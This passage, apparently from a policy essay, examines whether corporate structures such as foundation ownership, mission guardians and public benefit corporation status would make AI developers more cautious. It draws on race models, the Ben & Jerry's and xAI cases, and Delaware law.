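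These companies may have lasted as much because of their line of business as because of their owners. Founders tend to endow foundations with companies that are already successful, and people buy beer, chocolate and insulin in good years and bad. Foundation-owned companies that failed are also easy to overlook. A fair comparison would follow companies of the same age and industry under different owners. Ideally, some would have come under foundation ownership by accident, much as the Massachusetts companies got their boards.

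A foundation may still have reason to look further ahead than most shareholders. The Hershey trustees have to pay for a school that will still need money in fifty years. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes include providing a stable basis for the company's business and supporting medical research, and it can't support research for long if the company stops making money. Both owners therefore have a direct interest in distant profits. But Fried and Reiter cite work by Klick and Sitkoff, which found that the trust's control of Hershey created costs for other investors.

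If an owner like the Hershey trust controlled an AI developer, its interest in distant profits would lead it to take full account of what an accident might cost the company years later. But it would have no particular reason to consider the far greater harm to everyone else.

Some companies have no outside investors who might object to putting the mission first, because control has passed to owners with a wider purpose. At the clothing company Patagonia, a trust holds all the voting shares and a nonprofit holds the rest. A charitable foundation owns almost all of Bosch, the German engineering group, while a separate trust holds nearly all the votes. But a company without outside investors has to grow mostly on its own earnings and loans, and leading AI developers need far more money than those sources can provide.

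### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it accepted a board of eleven seats, nine of which belonged to independent directors who chose their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could ask for one of them to be removed.

These directors were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought would damage the brand, and they decided where the company's charitable money went. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, who was in charge of every employee. The directors could therefore forbid certain things but needed people who worked for Unilever to carry out anything they wanted done.

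For two decades Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's kept their arguments private. The directors released flavours supporting progressive causes, which cost Unilever little. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open. This account comes from the directors' own lawsuit. If it is right, the structure made a profit-seeking owner give something up, but nobody has published what keeping the plant cost.

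The later dispute began with ice cream sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to these sales. The licensee in Israel, Avi Zinger, kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on where they live. Ben & Jerry's could therefore leave the settlements only by leaving Israel. On July 19, 2021, it announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence, a decision that would have taken effect at the end of 2022.

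Within hours the two sides contradicted each other in public. The chief executive had added a sentence saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that it had not agreed to this and accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement.

Several American states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever's shares. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's shareholders. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by handing over the Israeli business, including the rights to the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic.

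The directors sued Unilever, and that December they settled. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. The two sides then disagreed over which groups should get the money, and the directors sued again in 2024.

In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company. One of them, Ben & Jerry's, had a board that its owner supposedly could not remove. Magnum changed the Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. This removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two directors the parent company had appointed. The former directors have challenged the changes in court.

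The boycott's cost to Unilever is uncertain. Fried and Reiter report that the company's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever had just published disappointing results, and rising commodity prices were squeezing its margins. News reports linked its chief executive's retirement, announced in September 2022, to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The boycott certainly did harm, but nobody has shown that it caused most of these losses.

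### Can guardians defeat their own purpose?

Fried and Reiter worry that guardians will do too much, given their incentives. A company can measure profit and reward managers for it, but nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" or "social justice" well enough to pay people for it. If investors can't replace the guardians either, only the guardians' own judgement constrains them. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians harm both investors and the mission.

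They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's, where directors who wanted to stop selling the ice cream in Israel ended up making its sale there permanent, and at OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman but he returned as chief executive. They expect few companies to copy either structure, and they favour letting a large majority of investors remove the guardians.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. Two have failed, while the third, Anthropic, has not had a public breakdown. This count depends on when the companies are judged, since anyone could have written a favourable account of Ben & Jerry's at any time in its first twenty years under Unilever. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such arrangements might work indefinitely elsewhere.

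Fried and Reiter also judge the Ben & Jerry's directors by the one dispute that went worst. Over twenty years, the same directors may have saved a factory, and they kept the company's charitable donations going well after Unilever's ten-year commitment ended. Their defeat in the dispute was also incomplete, since Zinger did not get the English-language trademarks. Judging whether the directors helped or harmed the mission overall would require comparing this whole record with what Unilever would have done without them, which Fried and Reiter don't attempt.

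*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) offers another possible explanation for the failure, which is that the structure left the subsidiary's mission at the mercy of an unchecked parent. On this reading, the directors had too little power. They could refuse to renew a licence, but they could not stop Unilever from giving the business away, and they did not control the managers who would have had to carry out their policy. Fried and Reiter come close to this view when they suggest that the directors may not have understood the limits of their power.

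The facts of the case fit this explanation at least as well. The reversal that Fried and Reiter treat as proof of double trouble happened because Unilever still had the means to bring it about. But OpenAI's case counts against the explanation, because the nonprofit's directors had full legal control of the company and still had to back down. Besides legal powers, a guardian evidently needs enough support from staff and funders for its decisions to last, or it has to choose disputes it can win without them.

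Fried and Reiter make a stronger argument about the open-ended mission. The Ben & Jerry's agreements tied the directors to the company's historical social mission, which had centred on matters such as sustainability, charity and farming. The company's articles called that mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott broke both limits, while the directors thought it followed from the company's values. The wording did not settle the dispute in 2021, and the people who wrote it in 2000 could not have known who would interpret it. Fried told Gioino that anyone designing such a structure should imagine less congenial successors to the current members.

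Novo Nordisk and Hershey have self-appointed guardians whom investors can't remove, and neither has had a breakdown like the one at Ben & Jerry's, so insulation alone doesn't cause such breakdowns. A breakdown seems to require both a mission that demands real sacrifices from investors and guardians who depend on those investors or their managers to get anything done. The leading AI developers are more likely than Hershey to meet both conditions.

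### Freedom to wait, and a reason to

People shielded from investor pressure have used their freedom in very different ways, with each group doing more of what it already wanted or had a duty to do. Managers in Massachusetts did more research, Hershey's trustees secured an income for a school, and the directors of Ben & Jerry's took a political stand that their owner opposed. In the companies that Bebchuk worried about, managers wanted an easier life or a bigger company to run.

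The Massachusetts result is the best evidence that insulation can lengthen a company's decision horizon, but the same effect in AI would bring both benefits and risks. The protected managers spent more on research and equipment. An AI developer that did the same would train larger models and build more data centres, and it might reach dangerous capabilities sooner. It could also spend more on safety research that takes years to produce results. We can't tell from the Massachusetts data which it would favour, because those managers weren't choosing between speed and public safety.

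If a developer has finished a model and its safety team asks for three more months, directors who are insulated from investors can miss the quarter's revenue target and keep their seats. They still need a reason to think the delay is worth it, which has to come from something other than insulation, such as a legal duty to the public, the convictions of whoever appointed them, or the company's own fear of an accident.

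## Would a more patient AI developer be more cautious?

A developer with a longer decision horizon has more reason to fear an accident five years away, but also more reason to want the leading developer's earnings at that point. If a delay would let a rival take the lead, these two reasons conflict, and a more patient developer may move faster than a less patient one.

### An invented example

Suppose a firm has finished a model and must choose between releasing it now and testing it further. Using made-up numbers, say that releasing now earns 10 at once and waiting earns 4. In five years the firm wins a prize of 100 if it leads the industry and its model has not failed disastrously by then. The chance of such a failure is 0.20 if the firm releases now and 0.05 if it waits. Let d be the weight the firm puts on year five, ranging from 0 if it ignores the future to 1 if it is perfectly patient.

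If the firm has an even chance of leading whichever it chooses, its totals are

release: 10 + (0.5 × 0.80 × 100)d = 10 + 40d

wait: 4 + (0.5 × 0.95 × 100)d = 4 + 47.5d

The firm does better by waiting if its discount factor d exceeds 0.8, which means it discounts the future at less than about 4.6% a year. In this case, a longer horizon makes the firm more careful.

Suppose customers and researchers leave for rivals during the wait, cutting the chance of leading from 0.50 to 0.35. Waiting is then worth 4 + 33.25d, which is less than releasing at every value of d. The difference is 6 for a firm that ignores the future and 12.75 for a perfectly patient one, which has more to lose by waiting because it values the prize more. Even a drop from 0.50 to 0.48 would be enough to make the patient firm release instead of wait.

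So far the firm has counted only its own losses. Suppose a failure also does harm H to other people in year five, whether or not the firm is leading by then. Releasing now raises the chance of that harm by 0.15. A perfectly patient firm that counts the harm in full will wait only if 0.15H exceeds 12.75, so H must be more than 85.

Once the firm counts the harm, greater patience can again lead it to wait, whereas the same increase in patience makes a selfish firm keener to release. With H at 100, the firm that counts the harm waits if d is above about 0.73 and releases otherwise.

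### A race between patient teams

The example treats the loss from waiting as fixed, but that loss depends on what rivals do, and they face the same choice. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out what happens when each team responds to the others.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

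Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is low, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.

The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

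s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With two fully hostile teams and µ at 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capabilities and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
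| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

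Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone knows every team's capabilities, the strongest team wins. It sets its safety level, s, equal to its lead over the second team divided by the level of hostility, e. This is the highest safety level at which the second team gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival therefore takes only 30% of the possible precautions.

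This model has no discount rate. A success is worth 1 whenever it comes, so the teams are as patient as they could be, and they still race. A lower e would stop them. A company that cares only about its own profit has an e close to 1, since it earns little from a rival's success. One that cares about the public should have a much lower e, because people can benefit from a safe AI whoever builds it. OpenAI has promised to stop competing with another project and assist it in certain circumstances, which amounts to promising to behave as if e were low. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a commitment by developers to share very large profits, which could also make losing less bad for them.

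But the model gives every team the same enmity, while a company's legal structure affects only that company. Each team in the model also chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the others' choices.

### How much of the hurry is impatience?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the reasons for racing. In the paper, three labs have AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning and are working towards AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

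Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, before a lab will accept it. In the main scenario, the required reduction is 0.083, compared with a total of about 1.39 for full-speed development, which is equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The lab's own discounting accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.083. Another 0.005 arises because each lab bears only a third of the danger that its speed creates, and the remaining 0.075 comes from competition for the prize.

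In Gan's formula, the two smaller parts of the hurdle are multiples of the discount rate. Perfect patience would remove them, but this would lower the hurdle only from 0.083 to 0.075. Judging by Gan's results for other settings, the labs would still spend between a quarter and a half of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would still be at least 66%.

Removing the contest makes far more difference. Racing labs finish in 18 months. If the prize no longer depends on speed, they take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%. If all three must keep to the same pace, chosen to maximise their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The labs in this last case are still selfish, since the model leaves out harm to anyone else. They slow down because a catastrophe would destroy their own profits and because waiting no longer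 puts any of them behind the others.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. Discounting accounted for little of that speed, so the contest had to account for the rest. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the hurdle is only 0.017, and perfect patience would remove nearly half of it. Patience may therefore matter a good deal if the danger is moderate.

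Gan also asks what one lab can achieve alone. If it almost stops capability research, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. Most of it would happen even if the rivals didn't cut their research, because the lab that stopped would itself add little danger.

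Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about patience. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises.

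If disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, the firms can sustain a safe pace together when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

but racing also remains an equilibrium as long as

λ ≤ (1 − g)α

The second threshold is higher because a firm that slows alone gives up all the growth from its own progress, while firms that slow together also avoid the damage they would have done to each other. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between these thresholds, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own.

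The discount rate appears in neither condition, so patience makes no difference when the danger is constant. Patience does help if the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, because patient firms give more weight to the worst part of the race, which comes last. Growing danger seems the more realistic assumption. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms would find it easier to keep to a safe pace if they took account of losses to society.

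They also find that secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams were safer when they knew less, but they could not react to one another. AI developers can react to their rivals, so the later result probably applies better to them, at least when they have some hope of slowing down together.

An experiment with human players suggests that a developer's position in the race affects its caution more than its general attitude to risk does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of such a race, which lasts nine rounds on average. The unsafe choice always brings a larger reward in the current round, but each one adds to the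 chance of losing everything at the end. Players turned to unsafe development mainly when they fell behind, and their risk preferences explained much less. A short game isn't enough to predict how a board would behave, but the result suggests that measuring a developer's caution while it is ahead may overstate how cautious it would be if it fell behind.

### The case for staying at the frontier

A developer that cares about the public might still refuse to wait, because it thinks the public is better off with a careful company in the lead. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) made a version of this argument about research. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If careful researchers hold back too much, they will be studying systems far behind the ones that matter. The company also acknowledged that safety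 research could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can influence what other companies do. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it has less effect when a company isn't leading, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

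Commercial success can also make governments more willing to listen to a developer. CA23 (2026) counts this in Anthropic's favour in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long pseudonymous critique, and thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Suppose the firm in the invented example believes that the public gains 100 if it leads in year five without a failure, compared with a rival leading. Waiting makes that outcome less likely, so the firm's concern for other people gives it another reason to release. Waiting is now the better choice only if the harm H exceeds 130, rather than 85.

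But this reasoning can justify every release. A rival is always close behind, so a delay always threatens the company's influence, which always seems more valuable later, when the models will be more powerful. The developer itself estimates how much good its leadership will do, and its staff and investors profit if the estimate is high. Each competitor can also use the same reasoning. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026, complains that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Its signatories include Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the takeover model described earlier.

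Defenders can reply that a lead is valuable because a company can use it to work on safety. In the race model, the leader's safety does rise with its lead. According to CA23, Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control and then pause, using its lead for safety research, but that lead will probably be less than a month. A developer with a one-month lead that pauses for three months of testing would end up two months behind.

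Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI can't be built safely. That condition is about whether to build AI at all, though, and gives little guidance about whether to delay a particular model. The frontier argument would be much more convincing if a developer said in advance what test result would make it give up the lead, and let someone else judge whether it had occurred. Without that, an outsider can't tell whether a company is saving its influence for the right moment or simply wants to win.

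Some developers have written a similar argument into their safety frameworks, the published rules for testing and releasing models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines provisions that let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. The justification is that the danger already exists, so matching the rival adds little to it. But a company can easily misjudge a rival's model or safeguards, and may then increase the total risk without realizing it.

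Understanding the danger doesn't seem to be enough to escape this reasoning. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race" (Fortune, 2026). This is one former employee's account, but it describes people who hurry even though they look far ahead.

### What a structure would have to change

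A corporate structure that only protects directors from impatient investors may still leave them racing competitors for longer-term rewards. To make directors more cautious, the structure must also change whose losses they consider or reduce what they lose by waiting.

A legal duty to the public, or a mission guardian with power over the directors, could bring H into the decision. But guardians who accept the frontier argument may approve the release out of concern for the public, so the outcome depends heavily on who they are and what evidence they demand. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

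Limiting the prize can make a firm more or less cautious. If the firm in the example could keep only 40 of the 100, it would wait once H exceeded 58 instead of 85, because it would lose less by falling behind. But it would also lose less from a failure. If waiting didn't affect its chance of leading and it ignored harm to others, the firm with the smaller prize would never wait, however patient it was.

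Rules that bind every developer would more directly reduce what a developer loses by waiting. Amodei (2026) argued in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Gan's results support this, though a company unwilling to give up commercial advantage for safety would also ask for coordinated pacing, and Anthropic's statements about pausing only alongside rivals fit either motive. A developer can adopt a wider duty by changing its own charter, but it can't stop its rivals from using the three months it spends on testing unless they agree to wait or a government makes them.

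## What does public benefit corporation status require of an AI developer?

Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) is the simplest way for a company to widen its duties. It needs only to amend its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. It can keep the same directors and owners, and nobody has to accept a limit on their returns. Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, and OpenAI's for-profit company became one in its 2025 restructuring. Elon Musk's xAI and the chatbot maker Inflection AI also took the status.

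### The rules in Delaware

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and the Delaware Code requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Almost any good effect on people other than the shareholders qualifies, including artistic, religious or technological effects, so a company can choose a very loose purpose.

According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic undertook in 2021 to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later certificates replaced the last phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity", but the purpose is still to develop advanced AI. A director could cite this purpose to justify either holding a model back, by relying on "responsibly", or releasing it, by relying on "develop".

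The statute requires directors to balance stockholders' returns, the stated benefit and the interests of people the company affects. It doesn't set how much weight each gets, so directors don't have to put the public first or even give it equal weight. Directors meet their duties if they were informed and disinterested and their decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself make a director interested.

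Directors who strike the balance badly will rarely have to pay damages personally. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the PBC rules, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate provides otherwise.

At least once every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. Unless its governing documents require more, the company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it. An AI developer could probably comply by setting a target for published safety papers, counting them and reporting the total to its stockholders.

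Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company, they need either 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. For a company worth $500 billion, listing would therefore reduce the required holding from $10 billion to $2 million. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, began the process of selling its shares to the public. Once it is listed, a foundation worried about AI safety could buy $2 million of stock and sue to try to make the directors more careful. The foundation would still have to show that no sensible person could have approved their decision.

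A PBC can drop its status through an ordinary amendment to its certificate, which the board proposes and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve. A conventional company can become a PBC the same way, according to H2O, an open legal casebook. Both changes used to be harder. When the Delaware General Assembly created the form in 2013, it gave shareholders who opposed a conversion appraisal rights, which let them demand a court-assessed price for their shares. The 2017 edition of the Delaware Code still had a section on those rights and on special votes, and dropping the status then required approval from two-thirds of the shares. Legislators repealed these requirements in 2020, which made the form more attractive to companies but also easier to abandon. A company can still set a higher threshold in its certificate.

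### One delay and one early release

Suppose the developer with the finished model is a public benefit corporation, and its directors wait three months for more testing. The company loses a $300 million contract as a result. As before, the testing saves shareholders at most $200 million in expected losses, so waiting leaves them at least $100 million worse off.

Suppose a fund with 3% of the shares sues over a delay. The board's minutes show that the directors read the safety team's report, asked what the delay would cost, and weighed that against $5 billion in expected harm to outsiders, and no director had a stake in a rival. The fund would almost certainly lose, because the court would not have to decide whether the estimates were right or whether it would have made the same choice.

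A conventional board would probably win as well, but it would have to defend the delay as good for shareholders. As Hart and Zingales (2017) observe in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the business judgment rule protects directors from most such suits unless they enrich themselves or admit that they are not maximizing value. The PBC's directors can admit this and give their real reason for the delay in the minutes, to investors and in court.

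Now suppose the directors read the same report and release the model on schedule. A teacher who has seen leaked test results believes they risked public safety to keep a contract. The teacher owns no shares, so can't sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to a person merely because the company's purpose or conduct affects that person.

The teacher might persuade a large shareholder to sue instead. The directors would reply that they had considered the danger and decided that humanity was better off with a careful company at the frontier. If they were informed and disinterested, the test that protected them when they waited would protect them again. Someone the model injured might sue for the injury, and a regulator could enforce any applicable safety law, but both could do the same with a conventional company.

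The public has a stronger representative when the organisation is a charity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that a state attorney general can usually sue to enforce the duties of a charity's directors. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep that power over OpenAI, which it said they would lose under the restructuring OpenAI was then proposing. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control in the end, and the company accepted a stricter duty on safety decisions than the PBC statute imposes.

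### Courts and companies outside AI

Courts have had few chances to decide what the balancing duty means. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports "very little public litigation" against directors over a company's purpose. The Delaware ruling that Cooley described in 2026 held that the Revlon rule does not apply to a PBC. Under that rule, conventional directors who decide to sell control generally have to seek the best price for shareholders. The ruling gives PBC directors more freedom to favour the public but does not require them to do so.

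Lawsuits are probably rare because few people who are allowed to sue have any reason to. A shareholder who thinks a company has been too greedy would have to pay for a case that is hard to win and might lower the value of their shares. It is also possible, though less likely, that directors have balanced everyone's interests well.

Listed PBCs provide little evidence about how the status affects hard choices. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva, and notes that all the listed PBCs are much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic. Veeva went public as a conventional company in 2013 and converted in 2021, which shows that shareholders in a successful listed company will accept the status. But one company that chose to convert can't show whether the status changes behaviour,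 and business software companies seldom have to give up a large profit to protect the public. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

The status has not kept investors away from AI developers either. SoftBank, which had objected to how OpenAI distributed its returns, paid the last of its investment after OpenAI became a PBC. Altman thought it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", according to Fortune (2025), but the arrangement he was discussing also kept the nonprofit in control. Given how little the statute demands, most investors probably don't expect the balancing duty to cost them much, though some may be willing to give up some profit for the public's sake.

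### Amoral drift

Even a board that takes its public purpose seriously may struggle to maintain it. Hart and Zingales call the gradual loss of such commitments "amoral drift", and in their takeover model it can happen even when most shareholders have a conscience.

A company can take a clean course, which earns π_clean and harms nobody, or a dirty one, which earns π_dirty and does damage d to other people. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who counts it in full. But shareholders apply this weight only to decisions for which they feel responsible. Asked to vote, a shareholder chooses the clean course if

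π_clean > π_dirty − λd

Suppose the clean course earns $100, while the dirty one earns $150 and causes $60 of pollution damage. Shareholders will vote for the clean course if their λ is above five-sixths.

Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the clean company and threatens to buy out holdouts later at a lower price. Small shareholders feel little responsibility for the outcome, so each is better off selling whatever the others do. If the bid succeeds, the seller gets $120 instead of the lower price, and if it fails, the seller can buy the shares back for $100. The bidder takes over, switches to the dirty course and makes $30. Nobody has a similar reason to clean up a dirty company, because the buyer would pay $150 for a company that would then earn only $100.

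For the finished model, waiting costs shareholders $100 million and spares other people $5 billion in expected harm. By the same formula, a shareholder who believed these estimates would vote to wait if their λ were above just 0.02, meaning they counted a stranger's loss at more than a fiftieth of their own. However, PBC status gives shareholders no vote on when to release a model, and it doesn't prevent them from selling to a bidder who would release it at once.

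Hart and Zingales think the drift is weaker in America than it used to be. Delaware's courts have made it hard for a bidder to threaten shareholders with a much lower price, and poison pills in effect force a shareholder vote before a takeover. Part of the remaining drift arises because many directors and fund managers mistakenly believe they have a legal duty to maximize shareholder value. They cite Martin Shkreli, who raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold as chief executive of Turing and blamed Delaware law. Hart and Zingales think he could have decided against the increase without fearing a lawsuit, because the damage to the company's reputation would have justified that decision.

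They doubted that benefit corporations would do much better. They reasoned that if shareholders can rarely win a suit over a failure to maximize value, a suit over a failure to follow a mission statement would be even harder to win. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that the benefit corporation form may be nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects most directors who choose to consider people other than shareholders.

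These objections are convincing about enforcement, but legal permission can still matter to a board that already wants to wait. If some directors hurry because they misunderstand their duty, a statute that plainly lets them weigh other people's losses corrects the misunderstanding and removes the excuse. It also helps where a conventional board can't plausibly appeal to shareholders' long-term interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Musk's bid for Twitter. Conventional boards can refuse a bid when they think the company's own plans are worth more, but Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers said the company was worth. Gadinis believes that refusing would therefore have breached the directors' duty, though they might have thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a PBC could have given that objection as their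 reason for refusing.

An AI developer's board could use the same freedom to turn down a buyer or customer that wanted a model before it was safe, but only if the directors wanted to. That freedom doesn't settle the frontier argument either. Hart and Zingales consider two companies selling the same product. If one spends more to be clean, its dirty rival may take the whole market and do greater damage. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, and directors with a balancing duty can answer that question either way.

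### How xAI dropped the status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and incorporated it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder, the company's purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada's reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's because they require an outsider to assess the company every year and the company to publish a report.

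xAI gave up the status in May 2024 and had not delivered the annual reports, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relates from an investigation by the broadcaster CNBC. It dropped the status so quietly that Musk's own lawyer, Marc Toberoff, was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation a year later. So was Fortune, in May 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time of the change, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission.

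A month after giving up its public benefit status, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis. At the time of CNBC's report, the turbines still lacked the pollution controls that xAI and its supplier had promised, and the civil rights organisation NAACP was suing under the Clean Air Act, which binds every company regardless of its corporate status. Nobody has shown that xAI dropped its public purpose to make way for the turbines, although the timing is suggestive. Keeping the status would probably not have stopped the turbines anyway, because xAI had already ignored its reporting duty without any obvious consequence.

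Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk, under questioning in court in 2026, agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI shares that risk. His rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI by then. There is no record that public benefit corporation status restrained xAI during the year or so it lasted, and the owner who adopted the status was free to remove it.

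### What Inflection's staff took with them

Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, kept its public benefit corporation status after Microsoft, already an investor, hired most of its staff of about 70 in March 2024. Microsoft also hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. News reports at the time put Microsoft's payment to Inflection at about $650 million, most of it for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection carried on under new management, selling AI to businesses.

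Microsoft obtained a licence from Inflection and hired its staff without taking over the company or changing its certificate. Inflection's directors could weigh the public interest when they granted the licence, but they could not make anyone stay, and their balancing duty did not apply to the staff's work at Microsoft, a conventional company. No dispute about safety seems to have caused the departures, so the episode is not evidence that Inflection became less cautious. It does show that a legal purpose offers little protection when a company's most valuable asset is its staff, who can resign.

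The argument about "superstakeholders" in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* fits this case better than Hart and Zingales's model. A private AI developer faces little threat from hostile bidders, but its staff and suppliers can cripple it by leaving. Staff paid only a salary would tend to prefer a stable employer, but those who also own shares can gain from risk. OpenAI's employees sold stock in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Altman told an interviewer in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers.

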